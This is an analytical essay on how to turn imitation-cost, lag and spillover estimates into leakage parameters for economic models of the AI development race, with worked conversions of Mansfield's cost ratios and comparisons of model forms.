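# Translating imitation estimates into leakage parameters for models of the AI race

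## What race models assume about leakage and what imitation studies measure

A race model is a simplified mathematical description of several developers competing to reach a powerful technology first. Economists have built such models of patent races since the 1970s, and AI risk researchers adapted them to study how competition changes the speed and safety of AI development. In an early example, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down. The fastest team builds the first AI, and the fewer precautions it took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

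The leader is the developer with the most capable AI, and a follower is a rival behind it. Either may be a firm or a country. Leakage is any flow of the leader's knowledge or AI models to a follower without payment to the leader. Because of leakage, followers rarely have to rediscover everything themselves. Many race models include a leakage parameter, which sets how much leaks or how fast. Depending on the model, it may be the fraction of a rival's research that a firm gets free, the fraction of the leader's advantage that disappears each month, or the size of a single jump after a theft.

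Modellers have to choose a value for the leakage parameter, which is hard to observe. Economists and AI researchers have instead measured related things, namely what imitation costs, how long it takes, and who cites whom. Turning those measurements into a leakage parameter takes assumptions that modellers often leave unstated.

### Gap, lag and catch-up time

The capability gap (G) is the distance between leader and follower on the model's capability scale. The lag (L) is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, published both figures comparing open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. On its index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, the best open-weight models had trailed since January by an average of 8 points, or four months.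 Eight points is roughly the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Catch-up time (T*) is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), which models a pause in AI development, distinguishes it from the lag. A four-month lag allows a four-month pause only if the follower gets no help from the leader. A follower that does get help needs more than four months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy as it closes in.

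### How knowledge leaks

Publication of papers, code and downloadable models is the most open channel. It can also reveal more than a lab intends. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a lab that wants to warn defenders about a dangerous capability but can do so only once it has verifiable evidence of the danger. A rival can infer from the warning how far the lab's research has progressed, and may make its own next investment sooner. More advanced labs in the model have more to lose from this, so they withhold more reports.

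People also spread knowledge when they gossip and change jobs. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that trade secret law does not cover an employee's general skill and experience, and cites a survey in which a third of AI-skilled workers with one to five years' experience had changed jobs within a year.

A product on the market reveals information, if only that it can be built. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives two cases. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release and with limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several labs followed within months, some using several times less training compute.

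Followers can also train a model on answers from the leader's model, a practice the industry loosely calls distillation. Reuters reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found increasingly sophisticated versions of it, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026). The practice counts as leakage because the follower does not pay for the research behind the answers, though it may well pay the ordinary price of each query.

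Some models treat theft as a single event. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of a role-playing game about AI competition. State players stealing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or algorithmic secrets was among the most common occurrences. Players in a game risk little by stealing, so this is better evidence of what people expect than of how often theft happens in reality.

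Knowledge flows both ways through most of these channels. Epoch AI notes that large labs read the academic literature and can copy smaller rivals' open models, and that researchers move to the rich labs as well as away from them. A race model in which knowledge flows only from leader to follower omits the reverse flow, so its leakage parameter has to represent the follower's net advantage, which is smaller than the total knowledge that reaches the follower.

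### Why the amount matters

When every team in the model of Armstrong and colleagues knows how capable the others are, the leader's precautions rise in proportion to its lead, up to complete safety. If the leader is below that ceiling, halving its lead halves its precautions. The model has no leakage term, since each team's capability is a random draw, but anything that shrinks leads will affect safety in this way.

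Leakage also changes the follower's position, which may have the opposite effect. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that lagging participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Leakage that keeps a follower close could therefore reduce both the leader's room for caution and the follower's desperation. An idealised experiment cannot settle which effect is larger.

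Economists have mostly worried that leakage discourages investment, because firms have less reason to develop an innovation that rivals can copy for much less than it cost to develop. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, repeats this argument but also reports that firms routinely introduced new products even though rivals could copy them for about two thirds of the cost, so cheap imitation does not necessarily prevent innovation. For AI, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates that newer rivals account for about four fifths of the market share that a frontier model loses to other products in its first year. Holding rivals' strategies fixed, it concludes that the race involves too little investment. Rivals win customers through their own research as well as by copying, so the four fifths measures competition, only part of which is due to leakage.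 A modeller who worries that AI is moving too fast may also welcome a weaker incentive to invest.

With complete leakage, the race can disappear. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models three labs going from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes them 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule on how much computing power goes to research. If every lab immediately publishes every capability finding, no lab can get ahead, so there is nothing to race for. Each lab's research also moves all the others forward, so each lab bears all the danger that its own work adds. In the model, the labs then slow to the 69-month pace without any rule.

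Those durations come from an illustrative scenario, and Gan notes that real releases fall well short of the ideal because labs release late and hold things back. The result still shows that more leakage does not always make a race more dangerous. Leakage shrinks leads and, when total, eliminates them, so where a real race falls in that range depends on how much leaks.

### What researchers have measured

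The evidence comes in three families.

- **Cost ratios** compare what an imitator spends to reach a result with what the innovator spent to reach it first. Mansfield's data on 48 products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries give an average of about 65 percent for cost, and about 70 percent for the corresponding ratio of times.
- **Lags** count the months between the leader's arrival at some level of capability and the follower's. The answer depends on the capability: Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, against four on the general index.
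- **Citations and spillover regressions** trace knowledge through references in patents and papers, or estimate statistically how much one organisation's output rises with another's research. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) finds that the productivity gains which spread as AI staff move between firms are two to three times those from other IT staff, and *The network advantage* (2026) finds that Chinese regions at the centre of scientific co-publication networks do better at patenting AI.

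Imitation studies report cost ratios, lags and regression coefficients, none of which are in the units a race model usually needs. A cost ratio leaves out how long imitation takes. A lag gives that time but not how much knowledge was transferred. A regression coefficient typically relates a change in one firm's research to a change in another's productivity, rather than to a change on a capability scale.

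### Four months behind

Units are the easier problem. The harder one is that very different amounts of leakage can produce the same measurement.

The lag between a leader and a follower doesn't show how much of the follower's progress comes from leakage. If the leader gains 2 points a month on some capability index and a follower 8 points behind keeps pace, the follower stays four months behind. The lag is the same for an independent follower, which gains 1.9 points a month from its own research and 0.1 from leakage, as for a copying follower, which gains 0.1 from its own research and 1.9 from leakage.

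The two followers diverge when leakage stops or the leader pauses. If a security programme stops all leakage while the leader continues, then after a year the independent follower is still less than five months behind, while the copying follower is more than fifteen months behind. Suppose instead that the leader halts and leakage closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, as Gan assumes in the model of a pause. The independent follower then catches up in about four months. The copying follower takes more than a year, because it gains less from leakage as the gap narrows and its own research is weak. People build race models to answer these questions, but the four-month lag is consistent with either answer.

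Calibration means choosing parameter values so that a model reproduces chosen facts or judgements. Data identify a parameter if a modeller could use them to tell one value of it from another. The four-month lag does not identify the leakage parameter, because a model can reproduce the lag perfectly with almost any value of leakage, provided that the follower's own research makes up the difference. A good fit to the lag is therefore not evidence about leakage.

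To break the tie, Gan uses a catch-up time of about 12 months together with a lead of four to eight months. Both figures are from the AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development. They imply a diffusion share, the part of the follower's current progress that comes from leakage rather than its own research. In a simplified version of the model, this share is 94 percent for a four-month lead and 58 percent for an eight-month lead. The full model, with a six-month lead, gives 81 percent, which Gan rightly labels as implied by the model and not directly measured. That figure is only as reliable as the catch-up time, which is a judgement in a worked example.

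People who have looked instead at what followers do have come away with very different impressions, as the case of the Chinese company DeepSeek shows. Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese labs, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* judges that DeepSeek's use of Claude would have a negligible effect on its V4 model, and describes much broader use by the other two, with over 3.4 million exchanges for Moonshot and over 13 million for MiniMax. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* credits V4 with real engineering advances but also says that distillation from American models saved DeepSeek hundreds of millions of dollars in research costs, perhaps billions. The two assessments of DeepSeek do not directly contradict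 each other, since the first is about Claude and the second is about American models in general, but a modeller would pick a very different parameter depending on which one they relied on.

Evidence on distillation in general is also mixed. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a practitioner's account, treats copied outputs mostly as starting material and credits the major gains to a lab's own reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error on tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI tentatively guesses, from evidence it calls patchy, that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs several times over. It also notes that MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs. This suggests that they did not receive finished recipes from the leader, since they would then have had little reason to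 experiment so much.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) state the problem most sharply, in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They want to know what the gap between the United States and China would look like if American labs slowed down, so they divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part derived from the United States. A race model needs a similar split, but their American-derived part includes smuggled chips and purchased training environments, which are not leakage in the sense used here. A modeller who used their division unchanged would set the leakage parameter too high.

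Going from evidence of this kind to a usable number takes five steps, and the order matters:

1. Find out which leakage parameter the model contains, and in what units.
2. Choose the measurement that comes closest to it, which is often not the best-known one.
3. Convert the measurement, and write down every assumption that the conversion needs.
4. Set a range that covers what the evidence leaves open, including the values that fit the data equally well.
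5. Run the model across the whole range, and test it against facts that played no part in the calibration.

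## Identifying which leakage parameter a model contains

A leakage parameter of 0.3 can mean that a follower benefits from 30 percent of the leader's research, or that the follower has about a one in four chance of catching up within a year, depending on how the model represents leakage. Race models, and the economic models behind them, treat leakage in six main ways, one of which is to omit it.

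### Models without a leakage term

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, give the equations for Armstrong and colleagues' model. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, and its score in the race is its capability minus its level of safety. Precautions rise with the lead, so the winner's chance of avoiding disaster is Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. Here Δ is the gap in capability between the top two teams, and e, the enmity, measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be compared with a disaster.

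Leakage can enter this model only through the gap, Δ. A modeller who thinks that 30 percent of the lead leaks before the teams choose their precautions can replace Δ with 0.7Δ. If e is 1 and the lead is 0.5, the chance of disaster then rises from 50 to 65 percent. Lowering μ by 30 percent has the same effect on average, since it shrinks all the gaps in proportion. With two teams, and with μ and e both at 1, the average risk rises from 67 to 77 percent. But μ also stands for how hard AI is to build compared with how hard it is to make safe, so changing the gap is clearer, because readers could mistake a lower μ for a claim about the technology. Neither method can represent a leak halfway through the race, because nothing in the model happens over time.

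*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) extends the model to states building a dangerous military technology. Capabilities are again random values between 0 and μ, but the better performer is not certain to win. The decisiveness parameter, m, sets how much a small lead raises the chance of winning.

Leakage and a lower m both give the follower a better chance, but they are likely to have opposite effects on safety. If two states spend equally on safety, with a lead of 0.5 and m at 4, the leader wins 88 percent of the time. Closing 30 percent of the gap lowers that to 80 percent, and so does cutting m to 2.8. Yet Emery-Xu and colleagues find that less decisive races, those with a lower m, are usually less dangerous, whereas states that discover they are close in capability cut safety drastically. A modeller who lowered m to represent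 leakage would probably conclude that leakage makes the race safer, when a smaller gap would make it more dangerous.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) does include time. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment, and a firm's capability is its starting level plus its own past progress. Neither firm's progress adds to the other's capability. If both go at full speed, the gap stays constant, and the follower gains only when the leader slows down. Leakage can therefore enter the model only as a smaller starting gap. If the leader pauses while the follower races, a 30 percent smaller starting gap lets the follower catch up in 30 percent less time.

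One version of this model includes a lag between developing a capability internally and deploying it, during which rivals cannot see it. The lag affects what a firm knows about its rival's progress but not how much know-how it receives. The companion model in Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) has a similar parameter for how quickly a firm learns that its rival has stopped. The firms in that model start level, so it has no starting gap to adjust.

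Some models include diffusion but have no leakage during the race. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that each decide whether to accelerate. The country that comes second receives a payoff B from adopting the technology after the other has built it. A higher B makes losing less bad, but it doesn't bring the follower closer to the leader during the race.

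### Spillovers of effort and of results

Economists who study research usually measure leakage with the spillover coefficient, β, the fraction (from 0 to 1) of a rival's research that a firm receives free. It has no unit of time because the standard models cover a single round, in which two firms choose how much research to do and then compete to sell the same product. Research lowers each firm's production cost per unit.

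In Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, research effort spills over. If firm 1 spends x₁ on research and firm 2 spends x₂, firm 1 gets the cost reduction it would get from spending x₁ + βx₂ alone. Burr, Knauff and Stepanova (2013), in *On the Prisoner's Dilemma in R&D with Input Spillovers*, use a common version in which the cost reduction is the square root of (x₁ + βx₂)/γ, where γ reflects how expensive research is. The square root means that x₁ + βx₂ must quadruple to double the cost reduction.

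Burr and colleagues show that in their model, both firms may do research even though both would earn more if neither did, but only if β is below 0.20. They think it plausible that most real spillover rates are in that range, but say this still needs evidence.

d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, let results spill over instead. Firm 1's unit cost falls by x₁ + βx₂, where x₁ and x₂ are now the cost reductions that each firm's own research produces. The expression looks identical to the one for effort, but diminishing returns apply at a different point. With spillovers of effort, they apply to the total of own and leaked research. With spillovers of results, each firm pays γx²/2 for its own result x, and the leaked part is added at full value.

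The best-known finding from this model is that firms that plan their research together but still compete in the market do more research than independent firms if β is above one half, and less if it is below. A firm's output rises with twice its own cost saving and falls with its rival's saving. One unit of the rival's research saves the rival 1 and the firm β, so the net effect on the firm's output is proportional to 2β − 1. The rival's research therefore helps the firm if β is above one half and hurts it if β is below. Firms that plan together take this effect into account, while independent firms ignore it.

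If the slope of demand multiplied by γ equals 2, joint planning cuts research by 29 percent when β is 0.3 and raises it by 45 percent when β is 0.7. A modeller who used this form to ask whether cooperation between AI labs would slow progress could therefore get either answer, depending on β. However, the model has no finishing line and no danger, so the result is about profits in a product market.

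The results form also has a problem at high values of β. Amir, Jin and Troege, in *On additive spillovers and returns to scale in R&D*, propose the test that a given research budget should achieve more in one laboratory than when divided between two that learn from each other only through spillovers. Suppose a single laboratory would achieve a cost reduction of 1. With half the budget each, two separate laboratories would achieve 0.71 apiece. If β is 0.5, each also gets half of the other's result, for a total of 1.06 each, which is more than the single laboratory achieves with the whole budget. With these research costs, the results form fails the test whenever β exceeds 0.41, which includes the threshold of one half. The effort form passes for every β below 1. Amir (2000), in *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers*, also judges the results form questionable for large spillovers.

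The threshold does not depend entirely on the results form. Burr and colleagues find that when effort spills over, the extra profit from joint planning disappears at a β of exactly 50 percent. But 50 percent of effort is a different amount of leakage from 50 percent of results.

In a 1990 erratum to their paper, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin expect β to be higher for generic research than for specific, applied development, and higher for standardised products than for specialised ones. They also expect it to be higher between partners in a joint project than between independent firms, reaching 1 if the partners integrate their laboratories and communicate perfectly. They suggest making β an outcome of the model instead of a fixed input. A single β may therefore be too simple for a race model in which, for example, labs can choose how much they publish.

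### Gradual and sudden catch-up

Many race models follow the capability gap over time, so they need a rate of leakage. In Gan's model of a pause, this is the catch-up rate δ, the share of the gap G that leakage closes per month. It adds δG to the follower's speed. The rate cannot be negative, but it has no upper limit because it applies continuously to whatever gap remains. If the leader stands still and the follower does no research of its own, leakage closes a fraction 1 − e^(−δt) of the gap in t months. Gan's calibrated value of 0.106 per month would then close 72 percent of the gap in a year.

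Because δ is a fraction, its value stays the same if a modeller multiplies the capability scale by ten, but it changes if the modeller switches to a logarithmic scale. Suppose the leader is at 100 and the follower at 25. Closing half the gap brings the follower to 62.5 on the original scale, but only to 50 on a logarithmic one. An estimate of δ is therefore usable only with the kind of scale it was measured on.

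Leakage can also come as a sudden jump. *Competition, Imitation and Growth with Step-by-Step Innovation* (Aghion, Harris and colleagues, 2001) models two firms in each industry that compete by improving their technology. The firm that is behind must draw level before it can take the lead. In the October 2000 version, the follower draws level at a rate of x + h per unit of time, where x is its own research effort and h, the leakage parameter, is the ease of imitation. Both are hazard rates, meaning the chance per unit of time that the follower draws level, given that it has not yet done so. Like δ, h can be zero or any positive number.

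A single success closes the entire gap, whether the follower is one step behind or ten. This assumption fits theft of the leader's finished model better than the slow spread of know-how through publications and hiring, where a larger gap takes longer to close. It also has the same problem as the four-month lag. If x is 0.5 a year and h is 0.3, the follower has a 55 percent chance of drawing level within a year, and three in eight of its successes come from imitation. But records of how often followers draw level would show only the sum, 0.8, and not how much of it comes from imitation.

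Aghion and colleagues find that a little imitation nearly always speeds up growth, while a great deal of it brings growth to a halt. Imitation leaves more pairs of firms level with each other, and firms do the most research when they are level because they want to escape the competition. But imitation also makes a lead less valuable, because firms expect to lose it sooner. A modeller who wants to know whether leakage speeds up a race therefore needs to know roughly how large h is, not just that it is above zero.

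### One-off transfers and deliberate sharing

The transferred share, s, describes a single event that reduces the gap from G to (1 − s)G. It lies between 0 and 1 and has no unit of time, so the modeller must decide separately when the event happens or how likely it is. If such events recur at random, their average effect is the same as that of a steady catch-up rate, δ, equal to the number of events per year times s. For example, three transfers a year, each closing 10 percent of the remaining gap, have the same average effect as a δ of 0.3 per year.

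In a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model transfers that the leader chooses to make. Two states do research, and each piece of knowledge brings a state closer to a breakthrough that ends the race. After each period, the leader may give the follower any amount of knowledge, from nothing to the whole gap between them. In the cooperative outcome, the follower stops its research and the leader hands over one older discovery for every new one it makes, so the gap stays constant until the leader reaches the breakthrough.

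This knowledge is not leakage as defined here, because the follower receives it in exchange for staying out of the race. The amount is also a decision made within the model, so a modeller should not set it from data on imitation. It does not correspond to a fixed s either, since a leader that is two discoveries ahead and makes another gives away one third of the gap, while a leader that is nine ahead and makes another gives away one tenth.

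Adding real leakage to this model could make a deal easier or harder. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the states cooperate only if the gap is exactly two discoveries. With a gap of one, the follower would rather race, and with three or more the leader has too little to fear. A leak of one discovery would make a deal possible if the gap was three, but would prevent a deal if the gap was two.

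### Reading 0.3 in each form

The table shows what 0.3 means in each form, assuming for the two rates that the unit of time is a year, the leader makes no progress and the follower does no research of its own.

| Form | How leakage enters | Unit | Range | Meaning of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No leakage term | Smaller starting gap or spread of capabilities | None | No parameter | Nothing, unless the modeller cuts the gap by 30% |
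| Spillover of effort | x₁ + βx₂, where x is spending | None | 0 to 1 | The firm benefits from 30% of its rival's effort |
| Spillover of results | x₁ + βx₂, where x is the result achieved | None | 0 to 1 | The firm gets 30% of its rival's results |
| Proportional closing | Follower's speed rises by δG | Per unit of time | 0 upwards | 26% of the gap closes in a year |
| Complete catch-up by chance | Follower draws level at rate h | Per unit of time | 0 upwards | A 26% chance of full catch-up in a year |
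| One-off transfer | G becomes (1 − s)G | Per event | 0 to 1 | 30% of the gap closes at once |

The same spillover coefficient β has different effects depending on whether it applies to research effort or to results. If two firms spend the same amount on research and results grow with the square root of spending, a β of 0.3 improves each firm's result by 14 percent when it applies to effort and by 30 percent when it applies to results. A follower that does no research would get 55 percent of the leader's result from a spillover of effort, but only 30 percent from a spillover of results. At this β, a spillover of effort gives the follower more whenever it spends less than about an eighth of what the leader does. For a modeller who expects followers to do little more than copy, the choice of form may therefore matter more than the choice of β.

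Both entries of 26 percent come from 1 − e^(−0.3), and they reduce the average gap by the same amount. With proportional closing, every follower ends the year with 74 percent of its gap remaining, while with catch-up by chance, about a quarter of followers have caught up completely and the rest are as far behind as before.

That difference matters when safety depends on the lead. Suppose precautions follow the rule of Armstrong and colleagues, and the leader has twice the lead it needs for complete safety. The leader is still completely safe if 26 percent of the gap closes steadily, but average safety falls to 74 percent if there is instead a 26 percent chance of losing the whole lead.

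### Questions to ask of any model

A parameter's symbol doesn't reliably show whether it measures leakage. In Aghion and colleagues' equations, β is the cost of research, and in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* it sets how much a rival's capability reduces a firm's profit. Stafford and Trager use δ for how much states value the future. It is safer to find the equation for the follower's progress and look for a term that contains one of the leader's variables.

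It also matters whether that term contains the leader's current research or its accumulated knowledge, because the two lead to very different predictions about a pause. In the two β forms, the follower receives a share of the leader's current research, while Gan's δ applies to everything the leader knows that the follower does not. With proportional closing, the copying follower in the four-month example needs about 13 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If it had instead been receiving a share of the leader's monthly results, leakage would stop when the leader did, and the follower's own research, at 0.1 points a month, would take 80 months to close the 8-point gap.

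The value of a leakage rate depends on its unit of time. Gan's catch-up rate of 0.106 per month is the same as 1.28 per year. Using 0.106 in a model that runs in years would make leakage close 10 percent of a fixed gap in a year instead of 72 percent. If a model gives no unit for h, the interest rate can help identify it, because the two have the same unit. An interest rate of 0.03 is almost certainly annual. Models that advance in steps need slightly different values from continuous ones, since an annual rate of 0.3 closes 30 percent of the gap in a year if applied once and 26 percent if applied continuously. If the steps have no stated length, as in Stafford and Trager's model, the modeller has to choose one before using any estimate that involves time.

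The models differ in the direction knowledge flows. In the spillover models, it flows both ways with the same β. In Gan's model, it leaks only from leader to follower, and stops if the follower gets ahead. In Aghion and colleagues' model, a firm benefits from h only while it is behind.

Using a two-way parameter for a one-way flow can produce the absurd result that the follower overtakes the leader by copying. Suppose the leader's research yields 10 units, the follower's yields 8, and β for results is 0.3. If knowledge flows both ways, the leader ends up with 12.4 units and the follower with 11, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.4. If it flows only to the follower, the leader has 10 and the follower has 11, because the formula adds the leaked results to the follower's own as if none of them overlapped. A modeller who wants a one-way flow can avoid this by making leakage depend on the gap, so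 that it falls to zero when the follower draws level.

The number of rivals matters too. If a modeller extends the effort form to five equal firms by adding up the spillovers, a β of 0.3 gives each firm free research worth 120 percent of its own spending, 30 percent from each of its four rivals. The modeller would therefore have to divide an estimate of how much a firm gains from all its rivals combined by four before using it as β in that model.

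## Converting imitation cost ratios

An imitator that reaches a result for 65 percent of what the innovator spent has an imitation cost ratio (c) of 0.65 and has saved 35 percent. To convert the ratio into a leakage parameter, a modeller treats the saving as the value of what leaked, then decides how much knowledge that saving represents. Depending on that decision, a ratio of 0.65 can become a parameter of 0.19 or 0.85.

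### The 48 products

Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) were the first to measure c, in *Imitation Costs and Patents*. According to Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, they picked major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the north-eastern United States more or less at random and asked about 48 products that these firms had recently introduced. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, so the figures for those come from experience. For the other 14, the innovating firm estimated what an imitation would take.

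Cost includes all spending up to the launch on applied research, product specification, a pilot plant or prototype, plant and equipment, and starting up manufacturing and marketing. If the innovator had a patent, the imitator's cost includes inventing around it. Time is measured from the start of each firm's applied research to the day its product went on sale. The ratio covers only legal imitation, so it doesn't measure the cost of imitating through theft.

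The average ratios of imitation to innovation are about 0.65 for cost and 0.70 for time. Dividing the first by the second implies that imitators spent money at about 0.93 times the rate of innovators. The rates are roughly the same, so the typical imitator was not running a crash programme.

The ratios varied widely around their averages. About half of the products had a cost ratio below 0.40 or above 0.90, and about half had a time ratio below 0.40 or above 1.00. According to Mansfield, much of the variation in the cost ratio depended on how much of the innovator's spending went on research, whether the product was a drug that needed regulatory approval, and whether it was a new use for a material that another firm had patented.

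For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation. In many of these cases, the innovator had know-how from making related products. Patents don't disclose this know-how, and rivals could not easily get it. The high cost of these imitations was not due to their being better products.

### Four conversions of 0.65

In the **spillover of effort** form, a firm's result depends on its own spending plus β times its rival's. If the innovator spends 1, its total is also 1, because it went first and had nobody to copy. The imitator spends c and gains β from the innovator's spending, so it matches the innovator when c + β = 1. That gives β = 1 − c, or 0.35 when c = 0.65. Diminishing returns don't change this, because two firms with the same total get the same result.

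**Spillover of results.** A fraction β of the innovator's result now leaks, and the cost of research rises with the square of the result. d'Aspremont and Jacquemin mention in a footnote that their spillover can mean imitating a rival's invention for less than it would cost to invent it, and the conversion relies on this reading. If the innovator's result is 1, the imitator receives β and has to produce 1 − β itself, which costs (1 − β)² times as much as producing the whole result. So c = (1 − β)² and β = 1 − √c, or 0.19.

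*The Role of R&D Technology in Asymmetric Research Joint Ventures* (Dakhlia, Menezes and Temimi, 2004) states the same model in money terms, which makes the formula easier to see. Each firm's own result equals the square root of its spending. An imitator that spends 0.65 therefore gets 0.81 from its own research, and the other 0.19 has to come from leakage.

**Cumulative progress.** A model that follows capability over time needs the transferred share (s) instead. Suppose that capability equals total past effort raised to the power ε, where an ε below 1 means diminishing returns. An imitator that starts with nothing gets part of the innovator's progress through leakage and must spend to make the rest. If that spending is 0.65 of the innovator's total (c = 0.65), leakage must have given the imitator the capability the innovator had after spending the first 0.35. That is s = (1 − c)^ε of the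 innovator's current capability, or 0.59 when ε is 0.5.

**Logarithmic capability.** On some measures of AI, each tenfold increase in computing power yields roughly the same gain. Suppose the imitator starts at 1 unit of cumulative effort and the innovator is at 1,000. The innovator needed 999 units to get from 1 to 1,000. The imitator needs only 65 percent of that, or 649, so leakage must have raised its starting point to about 351. On a logarithmic scale, 351 is 85 percent of the way from 1 to 1,000, so s is 0.85. The result depends on the range, and would be 0.62 over a tenfold range and 0.92 over a millionfold one.

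The table applies all four conversions to the average ratio and to the values that mark Mansfield's spread. It also includes a ratio of 0.25, which matters for the results form.

| Cost ratio (c) | β, effort | β, results | s, square-root returns | s, logarithmic over 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.93 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
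| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

Converting the average ratio gives a slightly different result from averaging the converted ratios. If half of all products had a ratio of 0.40 and half had 0.90, the average ratio would still be 0.65, but the average s with square-root returns would be 0.55 instead of 0.59. That difference is small compared with the gap between columns. The spread between products is larger, and a modeller who enters only the 0.65 row leaves it out.

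### Why one measurement gives such different numbers

All four conversions start from the same saving, 35 percent of the innovator's spending. Two of them, a β of 0.35 for effort and an s of 0.59 for results, describe the same leak in different units. If results grow with the square root of effort, a follower that receives 35 percent of the leader's effort and adds none of its own reaches 59 percent of the leader's result.

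The results form differs from the cumulative model because it assumes that leakage replaces a different part of the work. With square-root returns, early progress costs less than late progress, so 35 percent of the innovator's cost covers either the first 59 percent of its result or the last 19 percent. In the cumulative model, leakage supplies the first 59 percent and the imitator pays for the rest. In the results form, the imitator pays for the first 81 percent and leakage supplies the last 19 percent.

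How much the conversions disagree therefore depends on how fast returns diminish. With constant returns, the effort, results and cumulative conversions all give 0.35. If results grow with spending to the power 0.8, the results conversion gives 0.29 and the cumulative conversion gives 0.43. At a power of 0.5, they give 0.19 and 0.59. Even if c is exactly right, a modeller who doesn't know the returns to AI research can't tell which of these numbers to use.

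Economists have mostly argued about the two forms of β. Amir's *Modelling imperfectly appropriable R&D via spillovers* objects that the results form gives two firms' combined research increasing returns, even though each firm's own research has diminishing returns. As Burr and colleagues summarise the argument, the results form implicitly assumes that the two firms' findings never overlap, and adding them up lets the firms avoid diminishing returns. Amir concludes that the effort form suits more industries.

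Hinloopen and Vandekerckhove (2009), in *Dynamic efficiency of Cournot and Bertrand competition*, agree. They argue that rivals that sell similar products and start from the same technology are likely to discover some of the same things, and that what one firm finds will seldom fit perfectly with the other's work. They also point out that the results form has an odd implication, since a firm that has spent more than its rival may do better by giving its next euro of research money to the rival and waiting for the results to leak back.

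This objection matters little at the average cost ratio. With a β of 0.19, the firm gains from the gift only if its rival spends less than 4 percent of what the firm does. The objection matters more when imitation is cheap. The results form fails the test of one laboratory against two once β exceeds 0.41, which happens when c is below 0.34. Many of Mansfield's products had a ratio below 0.40, so the results form may be unusable for some of them.

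Joint planning raises research only when β is above one half. In the results form, this requires c to be below 0.25, far below the average of 0.65. In the effort form, β already reaches one half when c is 0.50.

The choice of form can also determine whether a result is possible. Burr and colleagues' dilemma, in which firms do research that leaves both worse off, requires a β below 0.20. *R&D as a Prisoner's Dilemma and R&D-Avoiding Cartels* (Amir, Garcia and colleagues, 2011) finds the same ceiling when results spill over. At a cost ratio of 0.65, the dilemma is therefore impossible in the effort form, where β is 0.35, but just possible in the results form, where β is 0.19. At a ratio of 0.63, it is impossible in both forms.

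Converting correctly prevents the mistake of calculating β in one form and using it in the other. A reviewer can catch this mistake by running the conversion backwards. If a paper cites Mansfield but uses a β of 0.35 in a results model, the implied cost ratio is 0.42, not Mansfield's 0.65. Even with the right conversion, the two forms can disagree. Amir gives an argument that makes the two research processes equivalent, but some of the models' main conclusions still conflict.

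### What the ratio leaves out

The conversions assume that an imitator's costs differ from an innovator's only because of leakage, but prior know-how also affects costs. Let k be the ratio of the imitator's spending to the innovator's on the same research if nothing leaked. In the effort form, the cost ratio becomes c = k(1 − β). A ratio of 0.65 then implies a β of 0.50 if the imitator is less experienced and k is 1.3, but only 0.19 if it is more experienced and k is 0.8.

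This also explains the products that cost at least as much to imitate as to invent. The simple formula gives them a β of zero or less, as if nothing had leaked. But if the imitators' lack of know-how made their research 50 percent more expensive, a ratio of 1 would mean that a third of the innovator's effort had leaked.

*Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States* (Mansfield 1988) suggests that the imitation cost ratio depends on who is copying. Firms in 30 pairs of similar Japanese and American companies reported how much they spent and how long they took to develop new products, using either outside technology or their own. With outside technology, the Japanese firms spent about 50 percent less and took about 25 percent less time. The American firms spent almost as much and took almost as long as they did with their own technology. Read as cost ratios, the spending figures would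 be about 0.5 for the Japanese firms and close to 1 for the American firms.

Outside technology can include licences that a firm paid for, so these figures don't measure leakage alone. But comparing each firm with itself removes much of the difference in know-how. If the contrast is even roughly right, a value of c for "the follower" is a poor guide to any particular follower.

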